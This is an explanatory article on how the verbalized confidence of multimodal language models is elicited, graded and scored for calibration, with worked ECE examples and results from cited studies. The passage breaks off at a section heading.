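# Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Multimodal Large Language Models: What It Is and How It Is Measured

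## Stated confidence and what it means for it to be calibrated

A multimodal large language model takes images, video or audio as well as text, and one that takes images and text is called a vision-language model. Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of coffee mugs, asks how many have no steam rising from them, and asks for the probability that its answer is right. The model might reply "4, confidence: 90%". The 90% is its stated confidence, which most research papers call "verbalized confidence". Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct.

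The confidence here is illustrative, but the mug question is real. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a test of tasks that people find easy. The right answer is 4, and models from several companies get it wrong. The five best models get 96% to 98% of the test's questions right on a single try. Someone who relies on such a model knows that it is usually right but can't tell which two to four answers in a hundred are wrong. A confidence score attached to each answer could in principle give them a way to tell.

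### What the number refers to

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one on the strength of those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. When the input includes a picture, another part of the network typically converts the picture into vectors first, and the model processes these along with the tokens of the question. Take an answer made of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, written in reply to the input $x$. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place, gives the probability of the whole answer:

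$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.72. A token confidence is a score that researchers compute from such probabilities.

The "90%" in the reply has a different origin. The model writes it as text, token by token, as it wrote the "4", and nothing in that process forces the figure to match any probability computed earlier. The two numbers also describe different things. Stated confidence is meant to be about the claim itself. Token probabilities, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim. For example, probability is split among "4", "four" and "four mugs", although all three make the same claim.

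A stated confidence is the model's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. It does not describe how clear the photograph is or how well the model counts in general. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, included this definition in every prompt they used: "The confidence indicates how likely you think your answer is true." *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reuses the sentence for questions about images, audio and video. In practice, an answer counts as right if a grader accepts it, and the grader's verdict becomes the correctness label, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

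In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) find that definitions of "confidence" and "uncertainty" vary across the literature and that some works use the two words interchangeably. They define confidence as how sure the model is that its output is correct, which fits the event above, and uncertainty as how much that confidence fluctuates over many trials and tasks.

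### The definition of calibration

Write $C$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the correctness label. A model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ that the model states.}$$

The condition for calibration comes from work on image and document classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that if a model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 of them should be correct.

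Calibration requires stated confidence to match accuracy at every confidence value, not just on average. For example, a model might state 0.9 on half its answers and 0.3 on the other half, and be right 60% of the time in each half. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, 0.60, but it is overconfident when it states 0.9 and underconfident when it states 0.3.

The condition also concerns groups of answers. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence is no evidence of bad calibration, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. Small groups provide little evidence either, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives ten independent answers at 90% will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

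The ten answers in this table are invented. They are far too few to judge a model by, but they are easy to compute with.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Correctness labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0.00 |
| Mean: 0.84 | 10 | six 1s, four 0s | 0.60 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60. Mean confidence is (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.84. A model is overconfident when its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy, and here the excess is 0.24. The term also applies within a group of answers, and a model that is overconfident overall may not be overconfident in every group. Both answers at 0.90 were right, so the stated confidence in that group was too low.

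### The reliability diagram

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which has confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Each point or bar represents a group of answers with similar confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Of the four points from the invented answers, (0.95, 0.75), (0.80, 0.50) and (0.60, 0.00) lie below the diagonal, and (0.90, 1.00) lies above it.

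Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. In the example, the point at 0.95 represents four answers and each of the others only two. The missing counts matter more for stated confidence than for most scores because stated values tend to cluster. The text-only models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. A diagram of such a model can have points based on many answers at its right-hand edge and points based on very few elsewhere, so it needs a histogram of the stated values beside it.

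*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) plots these curves for vision-language models on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Most of the models were overconfident across a wide range of stated confidence levels.

### Accuracy, discrimination and hedging

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 30% of its answers right and always states 30% confidence is calibrated, and a model that gets 99% right and always states 70% is not.

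Calibration also does not guarantee that stated confidence helps a user find the errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that is perfectly calibrated because it always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model in the table got six of its ten answers right, so it would also have been perfectly calibrated if it had stated 0.60 every time, but a user could not have told from those identical numbers which four answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest example, a system that guesses at random between two options and always states 50%.

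Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the numbers are accurate as probabilities. The invented model discriminates to some extent, since its average confidence is 0.91 on right answers and 0.74 on wrong ones, although one wrong answer has a confidence of 0.95. A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. If it states 0.30 on every right answer and 0.20 on every wrong one, it separates them perfectly, but the numbers are badly wrong as probabilities.

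A model's stated confidence can stay nearly constant even when its accuracy changes greatly. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2-VL-2B on a hundred photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and on versions of the same photographs that had been blurred, compressed, darkened or otherwise degraded. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the clean photographs, accuracy was 0.99, so the stated confidence looked respectable on a reliability diagram. On the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 0.22, but average stated confidence was still 0.87. Calibration became much worse even though stated confidence barely changed, because calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model.

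In most conditions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as chance. This finding is weaker than it sounds because every condition except the darkest had at most 13 wrong answers, and in the darkest, which had 78, stated confidence did somewhat better than chance.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a model could learn how often it is right at each level of difficulty and state that rate. Such a model might give 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. It would be calibrated, and its confidence would even discriminate a little between right and wrong answers, because wrong answers are more common among hard questions. But it would not have checked whether it read the particular image correctly.

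Verbal hedges ("probably", "it is hard to tell") are another kind of signal, and they have no fixed numerical value. Tian and colleagues used a survey of 123 people to assign values to such phrases. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected models' expressions of confidence in seven languages and argue that people's understanding of them is vague and differs between languages. Even when the speaker is human, the number a reader guesses from a hedge can be far from the speaker's actual accuracy. In Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of everyday inference from images and video, human annotators reported being unsure on 63 of 522 tasks but got 85.7% of those right, compared with 94.1% of the tasks they were sure about.

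Counting hedges among errors does not measure discrimination either. Kelly and colleagues found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. They did not label the correct responses, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether hedging is a sign of error or a habit of style. A model can also hedge in a reply and still state high confidence. Yang and colleagues show a vision-language model that repeatedly corrected itself in its reasoning, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

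### Where the practice came from

Lin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, using only text. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with a confidence, such as "61%" or "medium". The training target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They acknowledge that this could assign low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 just because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. The first models trained to state confidence therefore learned from group averages, which can be mistaken for self-knowledge. When tested on new kinds of question, stated confidence beat both token-based scores and a constant confidence on questions with several correct answers, but it was no better than the constant on multiplication and division.

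A year later, Tian and colleagues showed that chat models would state usable confidence numbers when asked, without special training. On three sets of factual questions, these numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, which the researchers mostly had to estimate by sampling repeated answers. Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, tested five models on a wider range of tasks and found them overconfident. Even where better prompts improved calibration, telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

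Xuan and colleagues applied the method to vision-language models on a large scale in 2025. Developers have been slower to adopt it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none covered calibration.

### What an image adds

A text-only model can go wrong by lacking a fact or reasoning badly, and a multimodal model can also misread the picture. *ThinkWise* (2026), a study of when multimodal models should reason at length, defines a perception error as misreading key visual information and building the reasoning on that mistake, and a reasoning error as reasoning badly after reading the image correctly. In the mug example, a model makes a perception error if it overlooks a mug behind another, and a reasoning error if it finds every mug, correctly notes which ones steam,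 and then reports the number that steam.

Perception errors are common. Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers on their test by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception; a second model attributed 72%. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that mainly test sharp eyesight from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and still attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture does not show directly, such as a motive or a hidden object, and only 5% were failures of logic. Both tests consist of questions that people find easy, so the proportions would probably differ on university-level geometry, for example.

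A model's single stated confidence has to cover both reading the image and reasoning about it. Suppose the model has a 0.95 chance of reading the image correctly and a 0.60 chance of reasoning correctly from a correct reading. Ignoring cases where a mistake still leads to the right answer, the answer is right with probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The result is the same if the two figures are swapped. A calibrated model should state 57% in both cases, even though a sharper photograph would improve accuracy in the second case and barely change it in the first.

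Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, make this objection to the single number and train models to state two, one for the reading of the image and one for the reasoning. Grading the reading separately is hard because the correctness label is 0 whether the model missed a mug or miscounted the mugs it saw. Their training data had no labels for the reading alone, so they estimated its reliability from the model's own token probabilities, including how much those changed when they masked most of the image.

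## How a model is asked for a number, and how its answer is graded

There is no standard way to ask a model for its confidence. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts on 11 models and ten sets of text-only questions. The reliability of the scores depended strongly on the prompt, but some prompts produced well-calibrated scores. They suggest that differences in prompts explain why Tian and colleagues disagreed with Xiong and colleagues about calibration.

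The table applies five formats to the mug question. The prompts are paraphrases and the replies are invented.

| Format | Prompt in short | Possible reply | Confidence in the answer "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and percentage | Reason step by step, then put your answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in tags. | 4; 90% | 0.90 |
| Zero to ten | Answer, then rate your confidence from 0 to 10. | 4; 9 | 0.90 |
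| Every option | Choose 2, 3, 4 or 5, and give the probability that each is right. | 2: 5%; 3: 20%; 4: 70%; 5: 5% | 0.70 |
| Top-K | Give your three best guesses and the probability that each is right. | 4: 80%; 3: 30%; 5: 10% | 0.80 |
| Second turn | Answer the question. Then, in a new turn: how likely is this solution to be right? | 4; then 85% | 0.85 |

Researchers usually compare formats by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A score of zero is perfect. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. A new prompt can therefore lower ECE by making the model state lower numbers or by helping it get more answers right, but only the first changes how the model assesses its own answers.

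### One answer and one number

Xuan and colleagues' basic prompt for vision-language models uses the first format in the table. The tags let a program extract the answer and the number. The model gives its confidence last, after writing its reasoning and answer. The prompts also contain a sample reply with a confidence of 80%, and that figure could influence the confidence the model reports.

Step-by-step reasoning is optional. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), which compares confidence measures for text-only models, uses a single guess without written reasoning because this did about as well as more complex prompts for many combinations of model, dataset and metric.

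The wording of a prompt can lower the confidence a model states. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one prompt that told multimodal models to act as a cautious and humble expert for whom 100% confidence should be rare, and another that asked for a lower and an upper bound instead of one number. Both prompts moved some of the numbers from two small models, MiniCPM-V-2.6 and InternVL2.5-4B, out of the top range. Wrong answers still often came with high confidence, so the prompts lowered some of the stated confidence without making the models much better at spotting their errors.

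Their results also show that a change in accuracy can easily look like a change in self-assessment. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMStar, a set of hard questions that require looking at the image. Its ECE was 0.35 with a prompt to analyze the options step by step and 0.51 with a prompt to probe each option internally. But its accuracy fell from 0.49 with the first prompt to 0.36 with the second, and that drop accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 difference in ECE. The step-by-step prompt also included an instruction to output only the numbers and the choice, so the result is weak evidence about written reasoning.

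One prompt format can give better calibration while another gives better discrimination. On MMBench, a broad set of visual questions, the same Qwen model had an ECE of 0.07 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.17 when it gave ranges. But with ranges, its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 54% with the step-by-step prompt (counting ties as half; chance is 50%). Ranges would therefore have been more useful for deciding which answers to check.

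### The response scale

Yang, Tsai and Yamada compared prompts that asked for a percentage, for a decimal from 0 to 1, and for one of five levels written as letters or words. With letters or words, the researcher has to decide what probability each level stands for.

A 0–10 scale was not among them, but we can work out some of its effects with arithmetic. If the model sticks to whole numbers, the scale has only 11 values. A model that mostly states multiples of 5 from 80% to 100% would then have three usual values (8, 9 and 10) instead of five, so more right and wrong answers would get the same number. A model that would have said 97% would have to choose between 9, which is too low, and 10, which means certainty.

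Scales can also cause misreadings. If the prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 and the model writes "0.9", it probably means 90%, but a program that divides by 100 will record 0.009. A reply of "1" is harder to interpret because it could mean 1% or 100%.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) cite Dai and Wang (2026) as evidence that stated confidence changes with the response scale. Kim and Kang themselves studied how the comparison between stated and token confidence depends on the text in which the token probabilities are computed. This dependence remained when they replaced a 0.0–1.0 scale with a 0–100 one, so changing the scale does not affect every result.

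### Several candidate answers

Tian and colleagues introduced Top-K prompting in 2023. The model lists its K best guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability becomes its answer. Listing alternatives is meant to make the model account for the chance that its first guess is wrong. An extension of this method asks for a probability for every option, but it only works directly when the options are known.

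*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three formats on text-only questions: a single number, Top-K with two guesses, and a probability for every possible answer, with the model told to make them sum to 1. The average ECE on three sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them medical, was as follows.

| Model | One number | Two guesses | Every answer, summing to 1 |
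|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |

Each model's accuracy differed by at most 0.01 between formats, so almost all of the improvement came from the stated confidence. The gaps between formats were narrower for three smaller models trained with rewards for calibrated confidence, but the third format still had the lowest ECE. For one of the three models, asking for two guesses did worse than asking for a single number.

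Most of the benefit came from requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues removed this requirement, the ECE of Qwen3-4B rose from 0.202 to 0.391, almost the same as with two guesses. The requirement works because a model that gives 30% to its second choice can give at most 70% to its first.

A researcher can also rescale the model's confidences afterwards so that they add up to 100%. If a model gives 90% to "4" and 60% to "3", dividing both by their total of 150% turns them into 60% and 40%. This rescaling lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions to 0.145, below its ECE when the model had to make the numbers add up itself. But on open questions, it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Open questions also need a "none of the above" entry, since the model can't list every possible answer. Without that entry, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open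 questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

Multimodal studies have not always imposed this constraint. The sample reply in one of Xuan and colleagues' Top-K prompts gives 95%, 80% and 50% to three different values of the same quantity. These add up to 225%, although at most one of the values can be right. A model that copies this pattern can name alternatives without lowering its confidence in its first answer, which may be one reason their Top-K results were unimpressive.

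Dang and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 100 for every option and deliberately let the total differ from 100, so that a model can rate several options as plausible or all of them as unlikely. This may be informative, but when exactly one option is right, numbers that don't add up to 100 can't all be correct as probabilities.

### Rating an answer in a second turn

In the last format, which Xuan and colleagues call self-reflection, the model first answers without giving a confidence. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the solution, and gives a confidence score. This gives the model a chance to check the solution first. A related method, P(True), uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when it judges a proposed answer.

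The second turn lets researchers ask about any answer, including one the model never gave. Kim and Kang also supplied answers, to test what affects stated confidence, but they placed them directly in the model's reply instead of using a second turn. On text-only questions, five models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the right answer got less in 22%.

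The exact wording of the answer mattered more. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. On questions they had got wrong, models gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The confidence a model reports when asked to rate an answer therefore partly reflects how familiar the answer looks to it.

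### Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting

The formats so far would work equally well for text. Xuan and colleagues designed Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting for images. It has two turns:

1. The model sees the image and describes it in detail. It also gives a confidence from 0% to 100% for the description, and it does not yet answer the question.
2. The model gets its description and that confidence back, together with the image and the question. The prompt tells it to consider both the image and the description and to take its confidence in the description into account. It then reasons, answers, and gives a confidence for the answer.

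For the mug question, the first turn might produce "five mugs, one partly hidden behind another; confidence 70%". When the model then counts the mugs without steam, the text already includes its note about the hidden mug and its 70% confidence. Only the confidence from the second turn enters the ECE calculation, so the result does not show whether separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning are reliable.

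Xuan and colleagues tested the method on IsoBench, which presents the same problems as images and as text. The problems involve function plots, chess positions, science diagrams and graphs made of nodes and edges. The researchers gave the image versions to two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba.

| Prompt | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 72B: accuracy | 72B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
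| Answer and percentage | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.537 | 0.431 |
| Top-K, three guesses | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.511 | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 0.477 | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.402 |
| Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting | 0.492 | 0.424 | 0.570 | 0.365 |

Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting had the lowest ECE at both model sizes, but its higher accuracy explains much of its lead. If the models were overconfident in every group, as their high ECE suggests, their mean stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For the 72B model, that is 0.968 with the basic prompt, 0.935 with Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting and 0.925 with self-reflection. For the 7B model, it is 0.944, 0.916 and 0.913.

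On this estimate, self-reflection lowered the stated numbers slightly more. Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting did better because the model got more questions right, plausibly because describing the image first helped it read the image. The added accuracy benefits users, but it is weak evidence that the first rating made the model lower its confidence more appropriately. Self-reflection also had the lower ECE on the chess problems at both sizes, and an ECE of 0.365 is still very high.

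### Replies without a usable number

Some replies contain no confidence score, or none that a program can find. Researchers then have to fill in a number or leave the reply out, and either choice affects the results.

When a reply is malformed, Dang and colleagues first search it for pairs of options and numbers. If the confidence is still missing, they set it to 50 out of 100. This keeps every question in the test, but it records a confidence that the model never gave. On a benchmark where the model gets about half of such questions right, the invented 50 will look well calibrated.

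Kim and Kang drop replies they cannot parse. This removed about 10% of replies in their worst case, Ministral-3-8B on a test of common misconceptions. Long answers often hit the 32-token limit before the model gave a probability, so the removed replies were not a random sample.

If a reply lacks the expected label, their program takes the first standalone number between 0 and 1 as the confidence. This rule set the confidence for 331 of 19,604 replies, and leaving those out barely changed the main result. The same rule would be riskier for questions about images, because the answer to a counting question may be "1", which the program could record as 100% confidence.

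Studies can lose whole models in the same way. Yang, Tsai and Yamada left out the Falcon and Mistral families because they had trouble getting those models to reply in the right format.

A refusal raises a further problem, because there is no answer for the confidence to describe. On sets of factual questions, Xuan and colleagues compute ECE only over the questions that a model attempted. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions, always states 90%, gets 49 right and declines the other 30. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 0.70, so its ECE is 0.20. If an analyst counted the refusals as wrong answers at 50% confidence, ECE would be

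$$0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.29.$$

If the analyst counted refusals as wrong answers at 0% confidence, the second term would be zero and ECE would be 0.14. The model behaved the same way in all three cases. Leaving refusals out is reasonable because they are not answers, but the resulting ECE means little without the share of questions the model attempted.

### Grading the answer

When the model picks a lettered option, a program can grade the answer by comparing letters. With open questions, requiring an exact match can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. For example, if the reference answer to the mug question is "4", "four mugs" is marked wrong.

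A looser rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. If the reference answer is "4", this rule accepts "4 mugs" but not "four mugs", and a simple version would also accept "14". A language model can grade by meaning instead, but it can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Wang and colleagues use exact matching for multiple-choice questions and a language model as the grader for open ones.

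The choice of grading rule can change measured accuracy a lot. Kim and Kang graded the same answers by exact match and by the looser rule, across 15 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy was 0.106 lower on average under exact match. Mean stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15 combinations, so models looked more overconfident wherever exact match lowered their accuracy. Kim and Kang left a fourth dataset out of this comparison because its exact-match accuracy was below 0.05.

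To see how grading errors create apparent overconfidence, take a perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If the grader rejects one in ten of the right answers because of their format, 81 remain. Measured accuracy is 0.81, and the model appears overconfident by 0.09 although nothing about it has changed. More generally, let $a$ be the true accuracy, $e$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

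$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)f.$$

With $a = 0.9$, $e = 0.1$ and $f = 0$, this gives 0.81. For a model that is right only 30% of the time, the same grader would lower measured accuracy by 0.03, because it has fewer right answers to reject. Strict grading therefore distorts the results of accurate models most. If a model gets 97 of 100 answers right and the grader wrongly rejects three, the measured error rate doubles from 3% to 6%.

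Marking correct answers as wrong also makes discrimination look worse. The model often gives correct answers high confidence, so the rejected ones count as confident mistakes. Accepting wrong answers can make the model look less overconfident than it is.

### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it picks that token with probability

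$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At low temperatures, a model almost always writes the most probable token. Suppose it is about to state its confidence, and "95" has probability 0.8 and "80" has probability 0.2, each as a single token. At a temperature of 0.1, the model virtually always writes 95. At 0.9, it writes 80 about 18% of the time, so its average stated confidence falls from 95% to about 92%. The temperature can also change the answer and the reasoning before it.

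Dang and colleagues measured ECE at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For one model on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many university subjects, ECE fell from about 0.56 at the lowest temperature to about 0.46 at the highest. It changed little on the other benchmarks. For four other models, ECE barely changed even on MMMU-Pro, staying between about 0.4 and 0.5 at every temperature. Raising the temperature therefore does not generally correct overconfidence.

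Part of the first model's drop in ECE could come from how missing values are handled. Higher temperatures tend to produce more malformed replies, and any reply without a readable confidence counts as 50. On questions where the model is badly overconfident, replacing high numbers with 50s would lower ECE even if the confidence it stated stayed the same.

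## Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number. To compute it, a researcher sorts the $N$ graded answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. ECE weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers and adds them up:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\right|$$

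Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, so empty bins have no weight. A model that always states 100% and is always wrong gets the worst possible score, 1.

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced the measure for binary classifiers in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They repeated it in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later work usually cites. In each of ten bins, they compared the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases. Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to classifiers with many classes by comparing confidence in the chosen class with accuracy, using equal-width bins. Studies of stated confidence generally use this version with ten bins.

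### Ten answers, two results

The ten invented answers in the table of stated confidence can illustrate the calculation. Guo and colleagues define each bin to include its upper edge but not its lower one, so an answer with a stated confidence of 0.90 belongs to the bin that ends at 0.90.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 |
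| Above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| Above 0.9, up to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.28.

Kim and Kang instead include each bin's lower edge, which puts the answers at 0.90 in the same bin as those at 0.95. These six answers have a mean confidence of 0.933 and an accuracy of 0.833, so the bin contributes 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, compared with 0.10 from the two separate bins. ECE falls to 0.24 because the underconfidence at 0.90 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.95.

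This rarely matters for an image classifier, whose confidence might be 0.8973 and almost never falls exactly on an edge. But models that state their confidence tend to give round numbers, and with ten bins every multiple of 10% is an edge. The two rules group these numbers differently, and neither grouping is more correct. The first puts 85% with 90% and 95% with 100%, while the second puts 80% with 85% and puts 90%, 95% and 100% together.

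The first rule also has no bin for a confidence of exactly 0. A classifier's top class always has a probability above 0, but a model can state 0% confidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, show GPT-4V doing this when asked to count the birds in a photograph of a large flock. A program that follows the definition literally would leave that answer out. Floating-point rounding can also change which bin an answer falls in. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 6 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.6, so a program that computes its bin edges this way puts an answer at 0.60 in the lower bin, even if it was meant to follow the second rule.

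### Why ECE often follows accuracy

ECE can never be smaller than the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy. To see why, write $g_b$ for accuracy minus mean confidence in bin $b$. Averaging the bins' accuracies with weights $n_b/N$ gives the overall accuracy, and averaging their mean confidences gives the overall mean confidence. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

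$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|g_b| \;\ge\; \left|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, g_b\right| = |\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}|.$$

The two sides are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign, because then no gaps cancel. This happens when a model is overconfident in every bin. In the example, the overall difference is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. When 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin, the model is overconfident in every bin and ECE is also 0.24. When they are in separate bins, the model is underconfident in one bin and ECE is higher.

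A model that nearly always states 95% confidence puts almost all its answers in one bin, so its ECE is close to the difference between 0.95 and its accuracy. If it gets 80% of one test right and 50% of another, its ECE is about 0.15 on the first and 0.45 on the second, even though its stated confidence was nearly the same on both.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 mathematical word problems. Both models stated an average confidence of 99.8%, but GPT-4 got 93% right and had an ECE of 0.072, while GPT-3.5 got 25% right and had an ECE of 0.748. The researchers ask whether GPT-4 is better calibrated or just more accurate. On these problems, the difference in accuracy accounts for essentially all of the difference in ECE.

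The same pattern appears with images and video. On six sets of questions that Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 and ECE from 0.55 down to 0.23, but their sum was always 0.96 or 0.97. A model that stated about 96% confidence on every question would produce the same figures.

The ECE still correctly shows that someone who took GPT-3.5's 99.8% at face value would be badly misled, unlike someone who did so with GPT-4. But a lower ECE alone is not evidence that a model is better at judging its own answers.

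ECE can also fall sharply while a model's ability to spot its errors stays the same. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a small network on graded answers to convert confidence scores into probabilities of being right. For the stated confidence of Ministral-3-8B on science questions, the conversion cut ECE from 0.581 to 0.003. Discrimination did not improve, as a random right answer outranked a random wrong one about 70% of the time both before and after. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can also push its ECE toward zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

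### Upward bias in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on average, because chance moves the accuracy in each bin a little above or below the stated confidence, and ECE counts both as error. If such a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE will average about 0.07 over tests of ten answers, 0.024 over tests of 100 and 0.008 over tests of 1,000.

For a calibrated bin with confidence $p$, the expected gap is roughly $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. Spreading the same answers over more bins leaves fewer in each and increases the bias. With equally full bins, the bias grows with $\sqrt{B/N}$, where $B$ is the number of bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues prove a bound with the same ratio for histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the share of positive cases in its bin. The ECE left after this correction shrinks at least as fast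 as $\sqrt{B/N}$.

The bias matters most when ECE is low. If a model states 95% confidence and its true accuracy is 50%, chance makes the measured gap larger in some samples and smaller in others but almost never reverses its sign, so the errors average out. An ECE of 0.45 is therefore barely inflated, while an ECE of 0.03 on 200 answers could come entirely from sampling noise.

A simple simulation can estimate how much of an ECE could be noise. It keeps each answer's stated confidence and randomly labels the answer correct with that probability. Averaging the ECE over a thousand such runs gives the value expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated confidences. For the ten invented answers in four bins, this average is 0.17, so more than half of the 0.28 could come from the small sample alone.

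### Choosing the bins

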